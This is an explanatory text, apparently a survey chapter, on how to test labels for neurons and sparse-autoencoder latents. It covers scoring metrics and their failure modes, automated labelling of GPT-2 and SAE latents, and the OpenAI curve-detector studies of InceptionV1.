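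The tour groups 1,056 neurons into families using visualisations, dataset examples and the weights that connect each neuron to its neighbours. Some neurons received only a few minutes' attention, and many of the families are grouped for convenience. Even for the visually convincing curve detectors, the tour doesn't establish which curves activate them, how they respond to borderline cases or how the network builds them.

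## Scoring a label against the unit's behaviour

A guess such as "this unit detects dogs" can be tested because it predicts which inputs will activate the unit and which will not. The analyst chooses a set of inputs, called the probing dataset, and records the unit's activation on each one. The analyst also needs to know which inputs fit the label. This information can come from people, an existing labelled dataset, another model, or a generator that makes inputs to fit a given label. A formula then scores how well the activations match the labels.

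The probing dataset should leave out the inputs that suggested the label, because a label that someone wrote after looking at ten photographs will usually fit those ten.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this procedure for image networks. They merged five image collections into a probing dataset called Broden, with labels for objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records where in an image a cat or a lamp is.

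For each unit k, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. They enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and marked every pixel above the threshold. Comparing this mask M_k with the pixels L_c that carry the label c gives the overlap, or intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where both sums run over the images x. Each unit gets the label with the highest overlap, and counts as a detector if that overlap is above 0.04.

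This cut-off is easy to meet. If the unit and the label each mark 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77. The fixed activation threshold makes high scores impossible for common concepts. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a mask covering 0.5% cannot score more than 0.1, even if it lies entirely inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

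People also judged whether each label described most of the 15 image patches that activated a unit most strongly. The units came from an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and the comparison covered only units that people had been able to interpret. In the first layer, people accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of labels written by other people. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% and 91%. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect, and the method cannot find a concept missing from its dataset. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

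In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of the fifth layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Bolukbasi and colleagues, by contrast, found that random directions in BERT looked just as meaningful as its neurons. The first study used an image network and the second a language model, but their tests also differed. Annotators in the BERT study saw only ten sentences with extreme activations at a time, whereas the overlap score used by Bau and colleagues also falls when a concept appears and the unit stays inactive.

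### A common form for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues show that the evaluations in 19 studies can all be written as

s(a, c)

Here a is the list of the unit's activations on the probing dataset. The list c has a 1 for each input that fits the label and a 0 for each that does not. It can also hold values in between, such as the share of raters who thought the label fitted. The studies differ in the formula s, the source of c, the probing dataset, and whether each entry stands for a whole input, a pixel or a token. The score does not involve the network's later layers, so it concerns only what the unit detects.

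Many of the formulas first divide the activations into active and inactive, for example by counting the top 5% as active. Three common scores are then:

- recall = active inputs that fit the label / all active inputs
- precision = active inputs that fit the label / all inputs that fit the label
- overlap = active inputs that fit the label / inputs that are active, fit the label, or both

In this definition of recall, the unit's activity is the truth and the label is a prediction of it. Some papers instead treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, which swaps the names of recall and precision. A reader comparing two papers has to check which convention each one uses.

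Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the three scores with a unit that activates only on pets. The probing dataset has six images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that detects pets, only overlap scores the label "pet" above the alternatives. Recall is equally high for "animal", which is too broad, and precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow.

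In the most common test with human raters, the raters look at a unit's top-activating inputs and judge whether the label fits. This measures only recall, as did the human test in *Network Dissection*. The test takes little work because nobody has to label the inputs on which the unit is inactive, but the label "animal" would pass for the pets unit even though it is too broad.

### Rare concepts

Half of the six animals activate the pets unit, but many real units are active on a tiny fraction of inputs. Suppose a unit is active, with activation 1, on only 10 of the 10,000 inputs in a probing dataset. The right label fits exactly those 10. Another label is too broad and also fits 10 inputs that don't activate the unit. A third is too narrow and fits only 5 of the 10 that do.

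| Score | Right label | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the unit agree. It varies little from one label to another, because on nearly all inputs the label doesn't apply and the unit is inactive.

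AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random active input fits the label better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. With the broad label, each active input fits better than 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive inputs and ties with the other 10, so the AUC is (9,980 + 5)/9,990, or about 0.9995. This is only 0.0005 below a perfect score, even though half of the inputs that fit the label are inactive. If the list c were perfect, the right label would still have the highest AUC, but a few labelling mistakes would be enough to hide such a small difference.

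Correlation compares how the two lists vary around their averages:

r = (1/n) Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where n is the number of inputs, μ is a list's average and σ its standard deviation. It falls to about 0.71 for both of the wrong labels.

Correlation loses this advantage under top-and-random sampling, a common way to save work by scoring only the inputs that activate the unit most and a few random ones. Suppose an analyst takes the 10 active inputs and 10 random ones. The broad label scores below 1 only if the random inputs include one of its 10 mistakes, which happens about 1% of the time. In the other 99% of samples, the broad label gets a correlation of 1 even though it is wrong.

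### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues devised a test for each of these two kinds of error. The missing-labels test deletes each 1 in the list c with probability one half, which makes a correct label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds 1s at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. They scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often each fell by more than 0.001. They used both real units from image and language models and simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. The simulated units were active on between 0.01% and 50% of the inputs. To pass, a score had to fall more than 90% of the time in both tests, for both real and simulated units.

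A second experiment used units whose correct label is known, mostly from the final layer, where each unit stands for one class or word. The researchers scored every unit with every label, ranked all the pairs, and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. The result is 1 if every correct pair outranks every wrong one, and close to 0 if the scores are no better than random guessing.

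The table gives the results for all 18 scores. The two label-test columns are for real units, and the last column is the average over ten settings in the second experiment.

| Score | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | how activation and label vary together | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.8765 |
| Cosine similarity | the same, without subtracting the averages | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.8666 |
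| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against recall | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.8406 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.8140 |
| Overlap (IoU) | shared inputs as a fraction of the combined set | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.8140 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | average accuracy on inputs that fit and on those that don't | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.8087 |
| Precision | share of fitting inputs that are active | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.8039 |
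| WPMI | how much likelier the label is on active inputs than overall | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.7999 |
| Balanced accuracy | average accuracy on active and on inactive inputs | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.7979 |
| AUC | how well the label ranks active above inactive inputs | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.7652 |
| Inverse AUC | how well the activation ranks fitting above other inputs | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.7569 |
| Accuracy | share of inputs on which label and unit agree | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.7215 |
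| Mean activation difference | average activation on fitting inputs minus the rest | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.6952 |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with label and activity swapped | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.6904 |
| Recall | share of active inputs that fit | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.6722 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | correlation on a biased sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.6606 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | rank correlation on a biased sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.3418 |
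| Spearman | correlation of the ranks | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.0853 |

Only the first five pass. F1 and overlap (IoU) are effectively one choice, because F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU) and so ranks labels in the same order. Inverse AUPRC narrowly failed on simulated units, scoring 89.5% in the extra-labels test.

The tests use random errors, but an analyst's wrong label is usually related in meaning to the right one, such as "dog" for a unit that detects terriers. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with real subclasses and superclasses from the WordNet dictionary, and the same scores passed.

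The known-label results depend heavily on which wrong labels are included as candidates. On the final layer of a vision transformer, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as labels, recall scored 0.9989 and correlation 0.9998. When the researchers added broader categories, recall fell to 0.0832, but correlation fell only to 0.9399. Every image of a terrier also fits "dog", so recall gives the narrower label no advantage.

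Cosine similarity is also sensitive to a constant added to the activations. Adding 1 to every activation in one network reduced cosine similarity's known-label result from 0.90 to 0.04, although the next layer could cancel that constant by adjusting its biases. Correlation is the better default because it subtracts the average first and so is unaffected. But passing the label tests does not prove that a score is good, and hidden units may behave differently from the final-layer units that dominate the second experiment.

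### Measuring correlation with human raters

Calculating the correlation requires checking every input against the label, not just the top few, which is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it would cost about $600 to test one label on one unit if three raters looked at each of ImageNet's validation images. The study also found that raters had an error rate of 13%, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a rater with that error rate would wrongly mark about 1,300 inputs as fitting a label that fits only 10.

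The solution is to show raters mainly the images that affect the correlation most. SigLIP, an image-and-text model, estimates how well each image fits the label, and raters are more likely to see images where both this estimate and the unit's activation are far from average. Each answer then gets a weight of p/q, where p is the image's probability under uniform sampling and q is its probability under the new scheme. The weights correct for the oversampling, which ordinary top-and-random sampling fails to do. A further step combines the ratings with the known error rate and SigLIP's estimate. Together, these changes reduced the estimated cost of scoring 1,000 labels from $108,000 to $720.

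The labels predicted the units' activations poorly. For 100 units in each of two image classifiers, the average correlations of five labelling methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Even a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variance in a unit's activation. DnD and MAIA, which use a large language model to write the label, both averaged 0.12. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from a list of concepts, averaged 0.16, and Linear Explanations averaged 0.19. The researchers suspect that the language models describe the top-activating images too specifically. Linear Explanations instead fits the whole range of activations.

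The winning method may have had an advantage, because it uses SigLIP to choose its labels and SigLIP also guided the sampling. But it still came first when the researchers left SigLIP's estimate out of the step that combines the ratings.

Rater errors probably lowered all five averages. The averages were probably also low because one short label cannot describe a unit that responds to several things. In an automated version of the scoring, a variant of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 on ResNet-50 with one concept per unit, and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts.

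### Generating images that fit the label

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, avoid labelling photographs by making new images. They give the label to a text-to-image model, run the generated images through the network, and compare the unit's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of their scores is the AUC, here the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a control image does:

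AUC = (number of pairs in which the generated image wins) / (number of pairs)

The other is the difference between the average activations, in units of the standard deviation on the control set.

The method was checked on final-layer units of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The images are therefore good enough to separate correct labels from unrelated ones. This is an easy test, however, because a random class name is rarely close in meaning to the correct one.

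The method has trouble with near misses. All 50 generated images of dogs would activate the pets unit, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". If the generator also produced a few goldfish for "pet", "dog" would score higher. The cats that activate the unit remain in the control set, where they count equally against both labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues trace this bias to the list c, which marks generated images as fitting the label and control images as not fitting, even though some control photographs show the concept. Many 1s are therefore missing, and researchers choose scores that missing labels barely affect. CoSy's two scores, AUC (the inverse AUC in the table above) and a version of the mean activation difference, both fail the missing-labels test. One solution is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combine the two in F1.

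The choice of score can make the same kind of label look excellent or poor. In CoSy, labels from a method called INVERT had an average AUC of 0.96 for the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. INVERT chooses its labels by maximising AUC, as Kopf and colleagues acknowledge. In the study with human raters, INVERT's labels for the same layer had an average correlation of only 0.13 to 0.16. The studies sampled different units, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

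Abstract labels are hard for the generator to draw, so a low score could mean that the label is wrong or that the generator failed. MILAN, for example, produced labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and its average AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.65.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

In 2023, OpenAI researchers published labels written by GPT-4 for about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. To score each label by simulation, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of ten text excerpts, five top-activating and five random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

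Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the passages fitted the label.

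Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. On average, a neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the phrases that fitted its label, and half of the phrases that activated it did not fit. The neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the labels still contain information. The test is also strict, since it counts any activation above zero as active.

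Top-and-random sampling explains how such labels could score above 0.8. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If a share p of excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For a token that appears in one excerpt in 10,000, that is 0.05%. Among the 300 neurons, the original score barely correlated with F1 (−0.1). All of these neurons had high original scores, so this correlation does not show how the two measures compare over the full range.

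Some of the labels are also too vague to score without interpretation. More than 30% of the 300,000 contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "pizza and related food items" might include all Italian food or only pizza toppings, and its precision depends on which the tester assumes.

### Labels that fit without a causal role

Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the labelled neurons affect the model's output. In their example, a neuron is labelled "years". If the model relies on that neuron for the year, copying its activation from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

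The researchers' tasks covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, and included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. In each task, they replaced the activations of a growing share of a layer's neurons. Choosing the neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. They found no task in which replacing a single neuron reliably changed the answer.

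A label can describe a neuron's activations perfectly and still fail this test. Suppose two neurons both activate on years, but the later layers give the first a weight of zero and use only the second. The label "years" is equally right for both, yet replacing the first has no effect. An effect can also be hidden when other neurons carry the same information, as can happen when an analyst removes a single unit. A replacement that has no effect therefore shows that the output did not depend on that neuron in that task, but the neuron may still matter in others.

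Wrong labels may also explain the failure in this experiment. Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test prompts, and replacing these had a much larger effect. In the first layer, replacing the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. This suggests that many neurons with a suitable label did not follow the concept closely, although the comparison favours neurons chosen on the test prompts.

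### Automated labels for sparse-autoencoder latents

Most automated labelling of language models now targets the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a label. The same model or another one then uses the label to predict activations on new texts. Besides simulation, researchers use detection, where the model decides whether a text contains anything that fits the label, and fuzzing, where it decides whether marked tokens fit.

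The benchmark SAEBench uses detection. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), its score is the share of new texts for which the model correctly predicts whether the latent is active:

score = (1/M) Σ 1[prediction for text m is correct]

Accuracy failed both label tests. Including many texts that activate the unit keeps a label that never predicts activity from scoring well, but the score then depends on which non-activating texts the tester includes.

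*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) guards against one-sided labels with a harmonic mean. A model reads four active and four inactive texts for each latent. If it matches a share r₊ of the active ones to the label and correctly rejects a share r₋ of the inactive ones, the score is

2 r₊ r₋ / (r₊ + r₋)

A label that fits every text has r₋ = 0 and scores zero. A moderately broad label can still avoid a penalty, because r₋ does not measure precision. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the broad label wrongly includes 10 of the 9,990 inactive ones. If the tester draws the four inactive texts at random, the chance that they include one of these 10 is about 0.4%.

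Harder negatives make such mistakes easier to catch. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 texts on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, takes examples from every quarter of the activation range, and has two language models test each other's labels.

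*From Input to Output* (2026) uses a language model to write difficult cases for each label: prompts that should activate the latent and closely related prompts that should not. It then measures how often the latent behaves as predicted, and separately scores the latent's effects on the model's output. Unlike the generated images in CoSy, the related prompts can expose a label that is too narrow. If the label is "dog" and the latent also activates on cats, a prompt about a cat will probably reveal it. But if the latent responds to both dogs and legal contracts, the prompts would miss the second pattern because contracts are not closely related to dogs.

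### High scores without reading the label

The way researchers build a test can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in public data, including fuzzing results for GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts latents and their labels. In texts that activate a latent, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest. In inactive texts, it marks a fixed number of random tokens. This number is the average count of active tokens in the active texts, including weakly active ones, so inactive texts get more marks (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9).

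A rule that only counts marks can exploit this. Given how many marks the inactive texts had, Chen's rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the labels, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Another rule, which inferred the pattern from the marks alone, scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Under top-and-random sampling, a simulator can also raise its score by telling active excerpts from inactive ones, even if it cannot predict which tokens activate the neuron. In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL, Chen used each excerpt's true average activation as the prediction for every token in it. This gave a correlation of 0.288, higher than the 0.160 from GPT-4's token-by-token predictions. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which was not given the averages, but it shows how much of the score can come from differences between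 excerpts. Chen therefore recommends reporting the correlation within excerpts separately.

None of this proves that the language models used these clues. When Chen gave active and inactive texts the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that published rankings of latents or autoencoders were wrong.

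Shuffling the labels is a more direct check of whether a model uses them. Chen had a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters simulate 49 latents. The text excerpts were cut at random positions so that the strongest activation was not always in the middle. The model's average correlation was 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with labels from other latents. Jev, a commercial model, scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels from other latents.

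## Testing a detector with made stimuli and its own weights: curve detectors

Automated scoring can cover thousands of units, but it checks each label on only a few inputs. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI instead spent months studying ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. They believed that all ten detect curves, each at a different angle.

Curves made a good test case. Most researchers accept that image networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt reports of detectors for ears or faces. Olah and colleagues place curve detectors on the boundary between the accepted and the doubted kinds. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could make its own test images and change one property at a time.

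Much of the work concerned one neuron, number 379 in the layer mixed3b (3b:379). The curve detectors in this layer respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels.

### Four claims in one label

"3b:379 detects curves" can mean several things. The team separated four claims:

| Claim | Meaning | What would count against it | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve itself activates the neuron | It responds to something that often comes with curves, such as clocks | Feature visualisation, attribution |
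| Generality | It responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | It responds only to, say, thin dark curves | Drawn images |
| Purity | It has no second, unrelated function | It also responds to something other than curves | Labelled photographs, attribution, weights |
| Family | The curve neurons together cover every orientation | Curves at some angles activate none of them | Rotated photographs, drawn images |

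A set of top-activating images that all contain curves would not settle any of these claims.

### Photographs from the whole activation range

The neuron's value before the ReLU averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. Positive values become exponentially less frequent as they grow, so strong activations are very rare.

In photographs sampled from the neuron's whole activation range, the response changed gradually. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the neuron's feature visualisation. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

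Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The sample took a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so it contained far more strong activations than a random sample would. The four labels were curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated. Images with different labels had clearly different activations. Hiding the activations stopped Cammarata from matching the labels to them directly, but Cammarata still knew the hypothesis and had helped to form it.

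The result looks weaker when each activation level is weighted by how often it occurs in ImageNet. Most weak activations come from images without a labelled curve, and most images labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team attributed this partly to the rarity of clear curves and to labelling errors, and did not report a precision–recall curve for the same reasons. Because the team treated the neuron as a classifier, "recall" here means the share of curves that activate it, which Oikarinen and colleagues call precision.

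Even a small rate of labelling errors can make the measured recall far too low. Suppose a million image patches include 1,000 clear curves, all of which activate the neuron. The neuron is inactive on 890,000 patches, and the labeller wrongly marks 1% of those as curves. That adds 8,900 false curves, so the measured recall is 1,000/9,900, or about 10%, although the true recall is 100%.

The team instead measured how much of the neuron's total activation each group of images supplies:

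share of group c = Σ_(x in c) a(x) / Σ_x a(x)

where a(x) is the activation after the ReLU. This gives more weight to strong activations. If 90 patches have an activation of 10 and another 10 have an activation of 200, the strong ones are a tenth of the active patches but supply 2,000 of the total of 2,900, or 69%.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activation of 3b:379. The team used it because it approximates how much each activation level affects the rest of the network. The approximation is rough because it leaves out the weights in later layers.

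The other 45% is a problem for the purity claim. The team explained these images as either labelling mistakes or noisy images that activated the neuron by accident. Attribution revealed subtle curves in many of them, and Cammarata reported that looking at hundreds of curves caused afterimages, which made faint ones hard to judge. The explanation is plausible, but someone who already knows that the neuron was active will probably look harder for a curve. A more convincing check would give a new labeller the disputed images mixed with similar ones that left the neuron inactive.

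### Are they curves or clocks?

Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so the top examples would also fit a "clock detector". To find out which part of each image activated the neuron, the team used attribution to the layer below, mixed3a. The neuron's value before the ReLU is approximately linear in that layer's activations, so each unit's contribution to that value is its weight times its activation. The team then generated images that activated the units with the largest contributions, positive or negative. These images showed that the neuron was responding to the curves in the photographs.

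These shares are approximate because more than one convolution connects the two layers. Olah and colleagues explain that curve detectors sit in a branch where one convolution compresses the channels and a larger one follows. Multiplying the two sets of weights together ignores the ReLU between them.

The pictures also tend to look curved whatever the photograph contains, because they are generated from the shares of the units that feed 3b:379, and those units mostly detect lines and simpler curves. Drawn curves are stronger evidence against the clock hypothesis, because they activate the neuron when no clock is present.

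### Rotating photographs and drawing curves

To test the family claim, the team took photographs that strongly activate one curve neuron, rotated them and recorded the activations of all the others. Each neuron's response rose smoothly to a peak at its preferred orientation and then fell, and as one neuron became inactive, the next became active. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same feature, but it doesn't show that the feature is a curve, because rotating a photograph also rotates everything else in it, such as the hands and numerals of a clock.

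The team drew curves of varying radius and orientation on a plain background and plotted the activation for each combination. Some of these drawings activated neurons more than almost any photograph, up to 24 standard deviations above the average activation on the dataset. The neurons responded most strongly to curves with an orientation and radius similar to those in the feature visualisation.

The plots had a triangular shape, with tightly bent curves activating the neuron over a wider range of orientations. Geometry explains this. Along an arc of length L and radius R, the direction of the line turns by

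L / R radians

so a 60-pixel arc turns by 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but by only 14 degrees if its radius is 240. A tighter curve is more likely to contain a stretch at the angle the neuron prefers.

Further drawings showed that the neurons respond to both lines and filled shapes, and in different colours, which supports the generality claim. Olah and colleagues report that the neurons still prefer different colours on the two sides of the curve. The neurons also respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. The team called this effect "combing" and listed several possible causes without settling on one.

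The neuron also responds weakly to straight edges in the right orientation, so it might detect any shape containing such an edge. To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle was closest to that curve. When the team gradually rounded the corner, the peak activation increased at every step. The neuron therefore prefers curves to corners, although angles are only one of the alternative shapes that could be tested.

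The same plots showed that barely visible changes to a drawn curve sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve at this angle" therefore predicts the overall pattern of activations well but can be badly wrong for a particular image. The team expected to find worse cases by changing individual pixels instead of just radius and orientation.

### Reading the detector from its weights

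Tests with images can miss a second function if none of the images triggers it. The weights provide a separate check because they determine the response to every input. Earlier layers of InceptionV1 contain line detectors and simpler curve detectors, and 3b:379 is built mainly from these. Its connection to each channel below is a 5×5 grid of weights.

For a simpler curve detector with the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid are arranged in a curve. Olah and colleagues interpret this as looking for a matching short curve at each point along the larger one. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. When the simpler detector's orientation is slightly different, the weights are often larger at the end of the curve where that orientation fits better.

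A simplified version shows how this produces the responses seen in photographs. Suppose the neuron takes input from simpler detectors at five positions along an arc. It adds 1 for each detector with a matching orientation, subtracts 1 for each with the opposite orientation, and has a bias of −1.

| Input | Matches | Opposites | Value before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full curve | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Straight edge touching the arc at two positions | 2 | 0 | 1 |
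| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Opposite curve | 0 | 5 | −6 |

The full curve gives the highest value and the opposite curve the lowest, as in the photographs. A straight edge gets a weak response because part of it matches part of the curve. The team used such partial matches to explain many of the weaker activations, which might otherwise count against the purity claim.

The weights rotate with the preferred orientation, so the ten neurons use nearly the same arrangement of weights at ten different angles. Understanding one neuron explains most of the others. The next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, which we would also expect if these neurons detect curves.

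Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation, but many of the smaller weights remained unexplained. Small weights can matter in combination. In the example, a hundred extra inputs with weights of 0.03 would add 3 if they were all active at once, compared with 5 from a full curve. Olah and colleagues accept that rare or weak responses to something else remain possible.

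### Building the detector by hand

If researchers understand how a detector works, they should be able to build one. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this with curve detectors, setting the weights themselves instead of training a network. Olah (2020) writes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. These layers turn simple edge filters into lines, lines into short curves, and lines and short curves into the final detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and the person who set them did not consult the original weights.

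*Curve Circuits* compares the two sets of neurons on drawn curves and finds that the artificial ones approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a label such as "something to do with curves" is too vague to choose 50,000 numbers. The match shows that the algorithm the team read from the weights can produce the main pattern of responses.

However, unlike the originals, the hand-built neurons cannot cope with varied colours and textures. The team's account of the circuit therefore explains how the originals respond to shape better than it explains how they generalise across colours and textures. The comparison also provides little evidence that the originals respond only to curves, since a plain drawing of a curve cannot reveal a response to anything else. To provide that evidence, the two sets would have to agree on photographs, including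 ones that activate the originals weakly.

Putting the hand-built neurons into InceptionV1 and measuring its accuracy would also test whether the later layers can use them. Because a 1,000-class network can lose a few neurons without losing much accuracy, the control should be the same network with the curve neurons switched off. High accuracy with the hand-built neurons would be evidence that the later layers can use them only if it exceeded the accuracy of this control.

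### Missing curve detectors

The family claim needed the most revision. To show which orientations a group of neurons covers, the team drew radial tuning curves. In these plots, the angle is the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance from the centre is the neuron's activation, so each neuron forms a petal. For layer 3b, the petals left two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. The team noted that "double curve" detectors, which respond to two different orientations, help fill these gaps.

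*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for the missing orientations. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons when tested on drawn curves, and others filled several of the gaps. One double curve neuron split mainly into three latents, one for each of its two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a stronger penalty on active latents. The maximum activation of the double latent fell, while that of the two single-curve latents rose. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples instead of a systematic survey.

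A latent can fill a gap even if no neuron prefers that orientation. Suppose one neuron responds to a curve at angle θ with strength cos θ and another with strength cos(θ − 60°). Leaving out the ReLU, their sum is

cos θ + cos(θ − 60°) = 1.73 × cos(θ − 30°)

which peaks halfway between them. With other weights, the same two neurons could produce a peak at any angle. The number of curve detectors in the layer then depends partly on how finely the autoencoder divides the circle.

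Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, take this further and argue that the neurons and the latents are both fragments of one continuous curve feature. Cammarata is among the co-authors. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its directions come in groups, or blocks, that become active together. It approximates a layer's activations as

x ≈ Σ_(g in S) z_g D_g

where S is the small set of active blocks, D_g holds the directions of block g, and z_g is a short list of numbers. The overall size of z_g indicates how strongly the feature is present, while the individual numbers indicate which version of it is present, such as the angle of a curve.

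One block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues gave it 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, and split its output into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve turns through 360 degrees. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

The second wave may explain an oddity that the OpenAI team had noticed in the layers before 3b, where curve neurons also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. A neuron that computes

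ReLU(cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)

gives 3 at its preferred orientation, 0 at right angles to it and 1 at the opposite orientation. The weak second peak comes from the wave that repeats every 180 degrees.

Fel and colleagues attribute the large number of curve latents to the autoencoder rather than the network. That seems right for the latents, but the neurons have a special status that arbitrary combinations of them lack, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, as Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. The wave pattern doesn't settle which description is right, because a set of neurons whose responses peak broadly and smoothly at evenly spaced angles would also put most of its variance into the slowest waves. Both descriptions fit the drawn-curve results. The original claim that the layer covers all orientations is better supported for the layer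 as a whole than for its ten single-curve neurons.

### The cost, and more complex features

The OpenAI team expected to spend a week studying the curve neurons but spent months. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", though it had studied few of those nearly as closely as the curve neurons. The team said it had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance. If so, the months of work mainly added confidence and detail, and revealed problems such as the fragile responses and the gaps.

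Nanda calls reverse engineering the weights the "gold-standard of evidence" but considers it labour-intensive and probably much harder to scale than interventions on activations. He also notes that the curve circuit ends at a neuron in the middle of the network. The circuit explains how the network detects a curve, but not how a curve leads to a particular classification.

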